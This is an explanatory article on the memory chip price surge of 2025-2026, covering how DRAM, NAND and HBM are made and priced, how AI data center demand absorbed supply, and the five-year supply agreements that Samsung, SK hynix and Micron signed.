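# The memory chip price surge and shortage warnings of November 2026

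## Memory chips and how they are made and priced

Memory chips hold the data and programs that computers, phones and servers use. In November 2026 they cost several times what they had a year earlier, mainly because companies building data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) were buying much of what a few large manufacturers could produce. Makers of laptops, phones and games consoles depend on the same factories, so the shortage also affected household goods. According to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from the market research firm Counterpoint Research, the revenue of the world's makers of DRAM, the most important kind of memory, grew 369% in one year. That figure, from the same month, measures growth in revenue rather than price.

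### The kinds of memory

DRAM (dynamic random access memory) is a device's working memory. It holds whatever the processor is using at the moment and loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its contents without power, so it is used for storage in phones, memory cards and solid-state drives (SSDs). An SSD combines NAND chips with a controller chip and the software that runs it. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026) gives response times of tens of nanoseconds for DRAM and microseconds for NAND. NAND is therefore far too slow to do DRAM's job, and nearly every device needs both.

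DRAM comes in several types. DDR4 and DDR5 are the fourth and fifth generations of the standard memory for PCs and servers. They usually sit on small removable circuit boards called modules, and a computer designed for DDR4 modules will not accept DDR5. LPDDR runs at a lower voltage to save battery power. Phone makers solder it in place, and some servers now use it too. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips with vertical connections running through the silicon. It sits right beside an AI processor, which needs data faster than ordinary modules can deliver. All DRAM other than HBM is called conventional DRAM.

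A buyer who needs one type of memory can rarely substitute another, so an older type can cost more than a newer one. In November 2025, modules of the older DDR4 cost more than DDR5 modules, and the gap was widening, according to *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025), a bulletin from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce.

Shops sell memory by the gigabyte (GB), while the industry prices chips by the gigabit (Gb). A byte is eight bits, so a 16 GB module holds 128 Gb, or eight chips of 16 Gb each. The price per gigabyte is eight times the price per gigabit, which can mislead anyone comparing news reports that use different units. Analysts also use bits to measure how much memory makers sold, as opposed to their revenue. Bit shipments are the total capacity sold in a period, regardless of the number of chips.

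### From wafer to chip

A memory chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Micron's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025) describes the process at one of the three largest makers. Micron's factories, known as fabs, use wafers 300 millimeters across and generally run 24 hours a day, seven days a week. Machines build up the circuits layer by layer, projecting each pattern through a mask, until the wafer carries many hundreds of identical chips. The chips are then tested and cut apart, and the good ones are sealed in packages. The finished products are run at high temperature to expose weak ones.

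Some chips never work, because a speck of dust, a trace of impurity in a chemical or a flaw in a mask can ruin one chip or a whole wafer. The share that works is called the yield. If a wafer carries 1,000 chips, the maker has 700 to sell at a yield of 70% and 900 at 90%, for almost the same spending on silicon, machine time and labor. Yield is usually poor when a factory starts on a new design and improves over months as engineers find the causes of failure. The other way to get more from a wafer is to shrink the circuits so that it holds more bits. Makers do this every few years with a new generation of process technology, and it has been the main reason memory has become cheaper over the decades.

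DRAM and NAND share several manufacturing steps, so a company can move some capacity from one to the other. Burch recounts that Samsung announced such a shift toward DRAM in November 2025. The shift helps DRAM buyers but hurts NAND buyers.

Increasing total capacity requires new fabs, which take years to build. A fab needs cleanrooms (halls with filtered air), very large supplies of power and water, and machines that only a few companies can make. Micron broke ground on a new fab in Boise, Idaho, in 2022. In September 2025, it told investors that it expected the fab's first wafers in the second half of 2027, and it later moved this up to about mid-2027. A second Idaho fab, still being designed in September 2025, was to add capacity only after 2028. Full output comes some time after the first wafers, because the maker still has to install the remaining machines and raise the yield, and large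 customers test a new product at length before ordering it in quantity.

Money alone does little to speed up fab construction. Micron warned in its annual report that many chip companies were building at once and competing for a limited pool of skilled construction workers, particularly in the United States, where few firms had built fabs in recent years. Even so, by July 2026 the company planned to invest more than $250 billion in the United States through 2035, according to Micron's *Latest News* (2026).

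### Who makes memory and who buys it

Costs on this scale largely explain why so few companies make DRAM. A maker must keep paying for new process technology even in years when it loses money, and over several downturns the weaker firms dropped out. Qimonda of Germany became insolvent in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012. Micron bought Elpida the next year.

Three large makers remain: Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. They took 37.8%, 28.7% and 20.6% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about 87% together, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). A company that sells a lot of expensive HBM will have a larger share of revenue than of bits.

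The trio's combined market share has fallen a little. It was 94% in the third quarter of 2021, going by the shares in Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Increases DRAM Market Share to 44% in Q3*. It was still 94% in the second quarter of 2025 but fell to 87% over the next twelve months, as Financial News (2026) reported from Counterpoint's data. Most of the difference went to CXMT, a Chinese maker whose share rose from less than 1% in 2023 to 10% by the second quarter of 2026, then slipped to 9% in the third. A few Taiwanese companies, including Nanya and Winbond, make older types of DRAM that the big three are dropping as they move to newer technology, and are growing fast from a very small base. The ranking among the big three can also change quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* shows SK hynix ahead of Samsung by 39% to 33% in the second quarter of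 2025 and behind it by 25% to 38% a year later.

Somewhat more companies make NAND. The big three all do, and so do Kioxia of Japan, Sandisk of the United States and YMTC of China.

Memory makers sell directly to their largest customers. These include the cloud providers that run the biggest data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the leading manufacturers of servers, PCs and phones. Micron's ten largest customers accounted for about half of its revenue in each fiscal year from 2023 to 2025. Module makers, such as Team Group of Taiwan, buy bare or packaged chips, mount them on boards or build them into drives, and sell the finished goods under their own brands to shoppers and smaller computer builders. Distributors and brokers handle much of the rest.

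When a maker cannot fill every order, it decides how much each customer gets, known as the customer's allocation. In a shortage, allocation can matter more than price. Late in 2025 the memory makers put server customers first, according to TrendForce's November bulletin, and PC makers with flat or reduced allocations turned to module makers for the rest. A month later, TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Dec. 2025* (2025) reported that some memory makers had cut off certain customers altogether. Those customers had to rely on modules, which cost them more than chips direct from the factory. Micron wrote in its quarterly report for the period to November 2025 that choosing among customers could strain long-standing relationships and lead to legal disputes.

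### Contract prices and spot prices

Memory chips sell at contract prices or spot prices. Large buyers negotiate a contract price with the maker for a month or a quarter at a time. Even longer agreements have traditionally left the price open. Micron explained in its annual report that customers were reluctant to commit to a fixed price in such a volatile market, so the two sides renegotiated price and quantity periodically. The spot price is what a buyer pays on the open market for immediate delivery. Module makers, distributors, brokers and smaller manufacturers do much of the spot trading, though large companies and the memory makers also take part.

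Most price figures in the news come from a handful of research firms, whose methods limit what the figures can show. DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center* describes how TrendForce's price-tracking division collects its prices. The division updates spot prices for the main chips three times a day. It can base most of these quotes on actual sales because it runs its own trading department; for rarely traded chips, it also considers bids and asking prices. It gets contract prices by asking the companies, once a month for PC and server DRAM and once a quarter for phone memory. Because the terms are confidential, it publishes only a high, a low and an average. Two firms buying the same chip in the same month may pay quite different amounts, depending on how much they order and how well they know the seller.

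In a shortage, the spot price often jumps before the contract price does. Makers send their output to contract customers, which leaves little for the open market, where buyers go when their allocations fall short. A modest number of extra buyers can then push the spot price up sharply within days. The contract price stays the same until the next negotiation, when the seller can cite the higher spot price and ask for more.

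Spot and contract prices can also move in opposite directions. In March 2026, contract prices for PC memory were soaring while spot prices fell because high prices had put off shoppers and retail sales were weak, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Mar. 2026* (2026). A drop in the spot price may therefore mean only that households have stopped buying, so by itself it is poor evidence that a shortage is ending. The reverse happened in July 2019, when nervous traders bid up the spot price after Japan restricted exports of three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed. Contract prices still fell by more than 10% that month, according to TrendForce data reported in I-Connect007's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019).

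### Why supply lags and prices swing

Memory makers are slower than most industries to increase supply when prices rise, because their fabs already run around the clock. In December 2025 Micron told investors it was working to raise output by getting more from its existing plants, moving production to newer process technology, and investing in new cleanrooms. The first yields small gains, and the other two take several quarters to several years. According to 凤凰网, Counterpoint put growth in bit shipments at only about 4% in the third quarter of 2026, when DRAM makers had record revenue, and expected the main new fabs to start production only in 2028.

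Stocks of finished chips can cover a shortfall for a while, but according to Burch they fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July 2025 to about three weeks by early December.

Buyers cannot adjust much either. Phones and servers do not work without memory, and redesigning them to use less takes time and makes them worse. Because the amounts supplied and demanded are both more or less fixed, a fairly small shortfall can raise the price a lot before enough buyers give up.

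Supply is also slow to adjust when demand weakens. Much of the cost of a fab is fixed, so idling it saves little, and makers tend to keep producing as the market falls. Prices can therefore swing widely. According to Micron's quarterly report, the annual change in its average DRAM price over the previous five years ranged from a rise of a little over 40% to a fall of nearly 50%, and in some earlier periods it sold memory for less than it cost to make.

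This produces a recurring cycle. High profits lead the makers to expand at about the same time, and prices collapse when the new capacity arrives together years later. The makers then cut investment, which leads to the next shortage. Customers make the swings worse by stockpiling when they fear a shortage and using up their stocks when prices fall. Despite these swings, each new generation of process technology made memory cheaper for decades, until the current rise took the price per unit back to about its 2007 level, according to charts by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire in TechSpot's *Memory prices have erased 20 years of progress in a single year* (2026). TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) suggests that the long-term agreements now spreading among large buyers may calm the cycle, though no downturn has yet tested them.

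The boom of 2017 and 2018 followed the usual course. Cloud companies were filling new data centers, and phones were carrying more memory each year. DRAM became so profitable that Samsung passed Intel in 2017 to become the world's largest chipmaker by revenue. Demand weakened late in 2018, just as extra output was reaching the market, and prices fell through most of 2019.

The next slump was harsher. Many people had bought PCs during the pandemic and did not need new ones in 2022, and device makers already had large stocks of chips. All three big makers lost money on memory in 2023, and they cut production and spending on new capacity. Micron's DRAM revenue rose from $10.98 billion in fiscal 2023, which ended that August, to $28.58 billion in fiscal 2025.

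## How AI came to take so much memory, 2023 to 2025

AI data centers led the recovery from the 2023 memory slump. In mid-2023, demand for PCs, phones and ordinary servers was still below Micron's forecasts, while demand from AI was above them. An AI server held six to eight times as much DRAM as a regular server and three times as much NAND, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023). AI servers need this much memory because of how language models produce text.

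### Why AI models need memory

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. The model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor has to read the weights again for each token. Some newer models use only part of their weights for any one token, but all the weights still have to be in memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with about 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights fill 140 GB. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, has 80 GB of HBM, so the model needs at least two H100s.

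The memory must also be fast. An H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its HBM, about 75 times the speed of a typical DDR5 module. It can also perform almost 1,000 trillion operations a second, or about 295 for every byte it reads. Writing text for one user takes only about one operation per byte, so more than 99% of the processor's arithmetic capacity goes unused while it waits for data. If two H100s each hold half the weights, reading them takes about 21 milliseconds for each token, which limits that user to about 48 tokens a second no matter how fast the chips can calculate.

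Operators get around part of this problem by serving many users at once, since one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. To choose the next token, the model also uses two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it has already computed for every earlier token in the conversation. It stores these in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. But each user's text needs its own cache, which grows with every token the user types or the model writes.

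The size of the cache depends on the model's design. A model has many layers, which process the text in turn, and each layer has several key-value heads, which store separate sets of keys and values. For each token, the cache takes up:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The formula includes a 2 because the model stores both a key and a value. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and uses two bytes per number. That gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes per token. A text of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, needs 33 GB. Ten users with texts of that length need about 330 GB, more than twice as much as the weights. The two H100s in the example have only 20 GB to spare, enough for about 61,000 tokens across all users.

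Engineers have found ways to shrink the cache. Llama-3-70B already shares each key-value head among eight of the units that do the comparing. Without this sharing, a text of 128,000 tokens would need 336 GB rather than 42 GB, according to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026). The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 compresses its keys and values, which reduces the cache to 1/57 of the size it would be in an unshared design. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model, keeps a full cache in only 16 of its 64 layers and uses 65,536 bytes per token, a fifth as many as Llama-3-70B, according to *Minima-KV* (2026).

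These savings reduce the memory each token needs, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text, and texts have become much longer. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Singh says they are pushing single requests from thousands of tokens toward hundreds of thousands or a million. If the number of tokens grows a hundredfold, a fivefold saving per token still leaves the cache twenty times larger.

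Operators keep some of this data outside HBM. They can move parts of the cache that they do not need immediately to the server's conventional DRAM or SSDs, and fetch them back later at lower speed. Some AI machines also use a lot of the low-power DRAM found in phones. Nvidia's DGX GH200, a very large AI computer of 2023, had 144 terabytes of shared memory, most of it low-power DRAM that Micron had helped adapt for servers. AI data centers were therefore competing with phone and PC makers for the same types of chip, as well as for factory capacity.

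### How HBM is built and what it costs in wafers

HBM is fast because it has a very wide connection to the processor. A DDR5 module sends data over 64 lines, while a stack of HBM3E, the generation sold in 2024 and 2025, uses 1,024. That many lines are practical only over a very short distance, so the stack has to sit close to the processor.

To build a stack, the maker thins the DRAM chips, drills hundreds of tiny holes through each one, and runs electrical connections through the holes to join each chip to its neighbors. This step is known as through-silicon via, or TSV, and Micron had too little experience with it when it entered the market, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production*. A separate logic chip at the bottom of the stack handles communication with the processor. A stack of twelve 24 Gb chips holds 36 GB.

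HBM uses a lot of silicon. The holes and extra connections take up space, so an HBM3E chip is about twice the size of a DDR5 chip of the same capacity, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023). Stacking also lowers the yield, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve layers were added successfully 98% of the time, only about 78% of the stacks would work.

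In December 2023, Micron estimated that HBM3E took more than twice as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits. Six months later, in its *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024), Micron put the ratio at about three to one and said it would be higher for HBM4, the next generation. The company still gave a ratio of three to one in December 2025. By June 2026 the ratio was more than three to one and rising, according to a Micron executive's remarks in an S&P Global research note (2026).

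Micron has an interest in a high ratio because it supports the company's message to investors that supply will stay tight. TrendForce's figures from early 2024 implied a lower one. *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* (Wu, 2024) put the HBM chip at 35–45% larger than its DDR5 equivalent and the yield at 20–30% lower, which implies about 1.7 to 2.1 HBM wafers for each DDR5 wafer. Later that year, TrendForce estimated that HBM needed 60% more wafer area and had yields of 50–60%, according to I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024). If DDR5 yields were around 90%, the ratio would be between 2.4 and 2.9, not far from Micron's.

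A memory maker with 100 wafers can use them all for conventional DRAM or move some to HBM. In the table, one unit of output is the number of bits that one wafer of DDR5 yields.

| Wafers moved to HBM | Wafers of HBM per wafer of DDR5, for equal bits | Conventional DRAM | HBM | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 90 | 3.3 | 93.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| 25 | 3 | 75 | 8.3 | 83.3 |

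Moving 10 wafers to HBM cuts the supply of conventional DRAM by 10% whatever the ratio. At three to one, it also cuts the total number of bits by about 7%. The last row roughly matches TrendForce's forecast that HBM would make up 10% of all DRAM bits in 2025, which would take a quarter of the wafers at three to one.

The makers had good reason to accept the loss of bits. TrendForce's *Manufacturing of HBM3e 12hi Products Requires Overcoming Learning Curve for Yield Rate* (2024) forecast that the same 10% of bits would bring in over 30% of the industry's DRAM revenue. If so, a bit of HBM would sell for nearly four times as much as a bit of conventional DRAM. Even with the extra silicon HBM needs, a wafer of it would earn almost 30% more than a wafer of conventional DRAM, though costlier packaging would take up part of the difference.

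### Losses and production cuts in 2023

The makers turned to HBM just after one of the worst years in their history. Chip prices had fallen by about 70% in nine months when Samsung announced a "meaningful" production cut in April 2023, Lee and Yang (2023) reported for Reuters. Company officials and analysts could not recall Samsung announcing such a cut before. Its chip division lost 4.58 trillion won (about $3.3 billion) in the first quarter, its first operating loss since 2009, according to DW's *Samsung records lowest quarterly profit in 14 years* (2023). The division lost 14.9 trillion won over the full year, according to Value the Markets' *Samsung reports decline in profit but anticipates business improvement driven by chips*. SK hynix lost 7.73 trillion won that year.

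By June 2023, Micron was starting almost 30% fewer wafers for both DRAM and NAND. It cut its capital expenditure for the fiscal year by more than 40%, to $7 billion, and its spending on fab equipment by more than half. It had just made an operating loss of about $1.5 billion on quarterly revenue of $3.8 billion.

Some of the cuts were hard to reverse when demand came back, because Micron had moved machines to its newest process technology rather than leave them idle. It told investors that other makers were reportedly doing the same. A wafer goes through more steps in the newer process, so the same machines finish fewer wafers. In June 2024 Micron expected to end its fiscal year with at least 10% less wafer capacity than at its peak in 2022. Each of the newer wafers holds more bits, which made up for part of the difference.

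Memory for AI was already selling well while the rest of the memory market slumped. SK hynix (2024) announced that it sold more than five times as much HBM3 in 2023 as in 2022, and that it returned to profit in the last quarter of 2023 after four quarters of losses. In early 2024 it held over 90% of the HBM3 market, according to TrendForce.

### The turn to HBM in 2024

As the makers began to recover, they spent much of their limited money on HBM. Micron planned to spend only slightly more in fiscal 2024 than in the year of the cuts, and most of the increase went toward HBM3E. Samsung intended to more than double its HBM capacity in 2024. The industry was using 93,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2023, and TrendForce expected it to use 270,000 a year later, as Clarke reported in eeNews Europe. Wu forecast 250,000, or 14% of all DRAM capacity. TrendForce expected HBM to take a larger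 share, 35%, of the wafers on the more advanced processes by the end of 2024, leaving DDR5 and the newer LPDDR chips to share the rest.

Customers also began ordering further ahead, because HBM takes more than two quarters to make, from the first step on the wafer to the finished package. By March 2024 most buyers had placed their orders for the year, and they could cancel only if the chips failed validation. By June Micron had sold all its HBM for 2024 and 2025, and had agreed prices for the overwhelming majority of the 2025 supply.

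Micron told investors that PC and phone makers were building up memory inventories because they expected data centers to take a growing share of output, and that many buyers were asking for 2025 long-term agreements earlier than usual. The company also predicted that HBM would help keep supplies of every kind of DRAM tight.

That prediction came more than a year before prices rose sharply, but it was not yet the consensus. In September 2024 TrendForce could not rule out a surplus of HBM in 2025, because the makers were adding so much capacity. It was mainly unsure whether they could get good enough yields from the new 12-layer stacks to use that capacity. If they had built too much HBM capacity, they could have moved wafers back to DDR5, and the shortage of conventional DRAM might have been milder or come later.

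### OpenAI's letters of intent

On October 1, 2025, Samsung and SK hynix signed letters of intent to supply OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with memory for Stargate, its $500 billion plan to build data centers. OpenAI (2025) announced that the two companies planned to scale up production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month".

Tom's Hardware compared the 900,000 figure with a worldwide DRAM capacity of about 2.07 million wafers a month and concluded that Stargate might take around 40% of total output. That comparison sets a future target against existing capacity. The announcement gave no date for reaching 900,000, no prices and no split between HBM and other types, and it referred to expanding production, not only reassigning it. Reuters' *OpenAI's Stargate project taps Samsung, SK Hynix for chip supply* (2025) described the agreements as letters of intent, which normally leave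 both sides free to walk away. The 40% is therefore best read as an upper limit on what OpenAI hoped to secure over several years.

Even so, other buyers had reason to worry. Two of the three big makers had said publicly that they expected one customer to want an enormous amount of memory, and new fabs were still years away. Anyone who needed chips in 2026 had an incentive to order early.

### The price rises of autumn 2025

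Conventional DRAM prices were already rising before the letters. According to I-Connect007, TrendForce forecast in late September that contract prices would rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter. The three big DRAM makers were moving capacity to DDR5 for servers, which kept PC memory scarce even though PC makers were buying less.

On October 29, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast to 18–23%, and by late November TrendForce expected 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). TrendForce attributed the October revision to larger server orders from cloud providers and did not single out OpenAI. The letters may have added to the rush, but the forecasts alone don't show by how much.

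Suppliers also began quoting prices by the month instead of the quarter. TrendForce observed that Samsung largely stopped making contract offers for a time, while its rivals waited to see what would happen. This left buyers bidding against each other.

Some of Samsung's memory chip prices for November 2025 were as much as 60% higher than in September, two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters (*Samsung hikes memory chip prices by up to 60% as shortage worsens*, 2025). The Express Tribune carried figures for individual products from Tobey Gonnerman, president of the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide. The contract price of a 32 GB DDR5 module rose from $149 to $239, or from about $4.70 to $7.50 per gigabyte. Samsung raised the prices of its 16 GB and 128 GB products by about 50%, to $135 and $1,194, and those of its 64 GB and 96 GB products by more than 30%. Gonnerman also said that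 many of the largest server makers and data center builders had accepted that they would not get nearly enough memory.

Samsung had come late to HBM and had moved less of its business to AI chips than SK hynix and Micron had. Jeff Kim, head of research at KB Securities, thought this now gave Samsung more pricing power in the rest of the market.

Spot prices rose much faster than contract prices. From the start of September to November 19, the spot price of a common 16 Gb DDR5 chip rose 307% and that of an 8 Gb DDR4 chip rose 158%, according to TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2025). Few large buyers paid such prices for most of their memory. Micron's average DRAM price rose only about 20% in its quarter from September to November, partly because it had fixed most of its HBM prices long before.

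The change in demand looks modest, but DRAM makers had little stock left to absorb it. In its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron raised its estimate of 2025 growth in world demand for DRAM bits from the high teens to the low twenties, in percentage terms, and its estimate of growth in the number of servers from 10% to the high teens. TelecomLead's *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025* (2025), citing TrendForce data, reported that makers were approaching zero inventory after a third quarter in which higher prices and larger bit shipments had raised DRAM revenue 30.9% to $41.4 billion.

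### Micron leaves the consumer market

On December 3, 2025, Micron announced it would close its Crucial business, which had sold memory modules and SSDs to the public for 29 years. It would ship products to shops until the end of February 2026 and continue to honor warranties. Micron (2025) said growth in AI data centers had led to a surge in demand, and it was leaving "to improve supply and support for our larger, strategic customers".

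The decision changed who could buy Micron's chips but did not reduce the number it made. Shoppers lost a brand whose owner, unlike the module makers, had its own fabs.

Micron's results for the previous quarter are further evidence of this. The division that sells to PC and phone makers shipped fewer bits than in the quarter before that, but its revenue rose 13% because prices had gone up. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, rose by 17 percentage points to 54%. The division that serves the large cloud providers shipped more bits and had a gross margin of 66%.

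### What forecasters expected at the end of 2025

By late December the shortage had reached shoppers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Japanese electronics stores were limiting how many hard-disk drives each customer could buy, Chinese phone makers were warning of higher prices, and Microsoft, Google and ByteDance were rushing to secure supplies.

Few people in the industry expected quick relief. Micron predicted that supplies of both DRAM and NAND would remain tight beyond 2026. It expected the industry to ship about 20% more bits of each in 2026, limited by supply rather than demand, and warned that memory shortages might hold back PC sales. It raised its planned capital expenditure for fiscal 2026 from $18 billion to about $20 billion, though a planned fab in New York would not supply chips until 2030 or later. It also expected the HBM market to grow from about $35 billion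 in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028, two years sooner than it had previously forecast.

TrendForce expected DDR5 contract prices to keep rising throughout 2026, especially in the first half. It also forecast that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E during the year, which would give memory makers a reason to move some capacity back to conventional DRAM. Ellie Wang, a TrendForce analyst, told Reuters in November that large customers were all working on long-term agreements with suppliers, some covering only 2026 and others covering both 2026 and 2027.

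## January to October 2026: output for 2027 is sold in advance

DRAM makers' revenue rose 80% from the previous quarter in the first quarter of 2026, to nearly $100 billion, according to Counterpoint figures in Telecom Live's *Global DRAM revenue surges 80% sequentially in 1Q26, nears $100 bn milestone*. Most of the increase came from higher prices. From March to May, Micron shipped only a few percent more DRAM bits than in the previous three months, but at prices more than 60% higher, according to its earnings call transcript, *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*.

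Prices then rose more slowly. Samsung's average DRAM price went up 20% in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能全售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应紧张* (2026), which cited the company's call. Counterpoint analyst Jeongku Choi believed that large customers by then cared more about getting chips at all than about negotiating the price. Many of them had signed contracts that reserved memory for five years.

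### Why AI agents need ordinary servers

Much of the new demand was for the DDR5 modules used in ordinary servers. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) attributed this to cloud providers moving from training language models to running them for customers. They were building general-purpose servers as well as AI servers, and ordering modules of many sizes.

AI agents explain part of the shift. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using other software. To fix a bug in a program, it may search the files, change the code, run the tests and try again if they fail. The model runs on AI processors with HBM, but the searches, code and tests run on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every server, which use conventional DRAM. Micron told investors in June that data centers were adding racks of CPU servers to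 control agents and run their programs, plus racks of storage for the text that agents build up.

AI data centers used to have about one CPU for every four AI processors. They now have one for every two and are moving toward one for each, according to Counterpoint figures reported by 凤凰网. Each CPU also comes with more memory. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, each has 1.5 terabytes, almost three times as much as in the previous generation.

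In June Micron raised its forecast for growth in the number of servers in 2026 from a low double-digit percentage to the high teens. Because memory was so scarce, server buyers were putting less of it in each machine than planned so they could ship more machines.

### HBM loses its price advantage

Counterpoint found that HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but HBM's share of all DRAM revenue fell. That share must have fallen by more than half, since total DRAM revenue rose to 4.7 times its level of a year earlier. Revenue from DDR memory grew 500% over the same year, and revenue from LPDDR grew nearly 400%. In TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, Brady Wang, an associate director at Counterpoint, attributed the "unprecedented demand for conventional DRAM" to AI agents.

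Most HBM prices were agreed well in advance, so HBM missed the steep price rises of early 2026. Its average price in the second quarter was lower than a year earlier because HBM3E had become cheaper and HBM4 was late, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*. This helps explain why SK hynix, the largest HBM maker, lost ground to Samsung in total DRAM revenue even as its own sales grew.

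It also weakened the financial case that had drawn the makers to HBM when a bit of it sold for nearly four times as much as a bit of conventional DRAM. By late October 2026, Counterpoint's research director MS Hwang put DRAM at about $2 per gigabit, with HBM4 heading toward $4, TechRadar reported. If HBM4 sold for twice as much per bit but needed three times as many wafers to produce the same number of bits, each wafer would bring in only about two-thirds as much as a wafer of conventional DRAM. If it needed just twice as many, revenue per wafer would be equal, before the extra cost of stacking. These estimates are rough because the $2 figure is an average over many products.

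On those numbers, a maker would do better to move wafers back to DDR5, but HBM prices began to catch up. According to 鲍's *美光电话会*, Micron said on September 30 that it had contracts for most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices, which narrowed the gap in profit margin with conventional DRAM. HBM buyers could hardly refuse the higher prices, since their AI processors are useless without it. 권 and 박's *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (2026) reported that SK hynix had requests for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, and that some customers were considering stacks of eight chips instead of twelve. PC and phone makers therefore have little reason to hope that many wafers will move back to conventional DRAM.

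### What the long-term agreements contain

Micron announced its first five-year agreement in March 2026, according to MarketBeat (2026). It had signed 16 by late June and 26 by the end of September. Samsung and SK hynix also settled on five years, up from the three that had been usual a year earlier, according to 박's (2026) comparison of the three makers, *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*.

Micron has disclosed the most about its terms. The customer commits to specific quantities and has to pay for them even if it no longer wants the chips, which is known as take-or-pay. In the largest agreements, the price follows the market between a floor and a ceiling, with a reset every quarter, according to Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026*. With a floor of $6 and a ceiling of $10, for example, the customer would pay $10 when the market price is $15, $8 when it is $8, and $6 when it is $4.

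Micron generally set the ceiling for existing products at the market price of the second quarter of 2026, so these customers avoided later increases. In return, they accepted a high floor price, at which Micron still expects a gross margin well above that of its best quarter in any earlier cycle. A few agreements have a fixed price or no price limits. Micron and its customers will negotiate a premium for new products as they appear.

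By the end of September, customers had also committed $32 billion to Micron, nearly all of it in cash deposits. Micron returns the deposits mainly in the second half of an agreement's term, but a customer that backs out of its agreement loses its deposit, according to Fortune (2026). The agreements guaranteed Micron about $150 billion in revenue at minimum prices and quantities, so the deposits covered roughly a fifth of what customers had promised to pay.

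The other two makers have said less about their terms.

| | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 10 signed, 10 under negotiation (October) | 14 signed (October) | 26 signed, including extensions (September) |
| Usual length | Five years, with a year added each year | Five years, some customers asking for longer | Five years, three for the car industry |
| Price | Floor for standard products | Follows the market within an agreed range | Floor and ceiling in the largest agreements |
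| Money up front | Prepayments | Deposits, varying by customer | $32 billion, mostly cash |
| Output covered | Target of 60–70% of capacity in 2030 | More than half of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | About 20% of DRAM and a third of NAND under the first 16 |

The makers rarely name their customers. Samsung said in July that it had finalized agreements with its five biggest data center customers, which people in the industry take to be Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. Nvidia made a multi-year supply and development agreement with SK hynix in June (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement*).

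Some much smaller companies have signed too. Nine of Micron's first 16 agreements were with automotive suppliers. *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중* (권, 2026) reports that by October phone makers were also asking Samsung for agreements, and that Samsung had little spare output to offer even to customers who already had one.

### How much of 2027 was sold

Samsung announced on October 29 that it had sold all its 2027 HBM output at the prices it wanted, and customers were still asking for more (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). Samsung did not make the same claim about its conventional DRAM. KB Securities, a South Korean brokerage, estimated that customers had booked 80% of Samsung's total memory output for 2027, made up of all the HBM and 70% of the conventional DRAM and NAND (EconoTimes, 2026, *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output*). A month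 later, *Samsung's memory chip production capacity through 2029 is already booked* (Shaik, 2026) reported that Samsung had orders for most of its capacity through 2029.

SK hynix told investors on October 28 that it had in effect sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판* (박, 2026) reported that this total included purchases customers were still discussing. Signed agreements covered more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the company intended to keep the share at about that level. Micron had customer commitments for more than 75% of its 2027 output.

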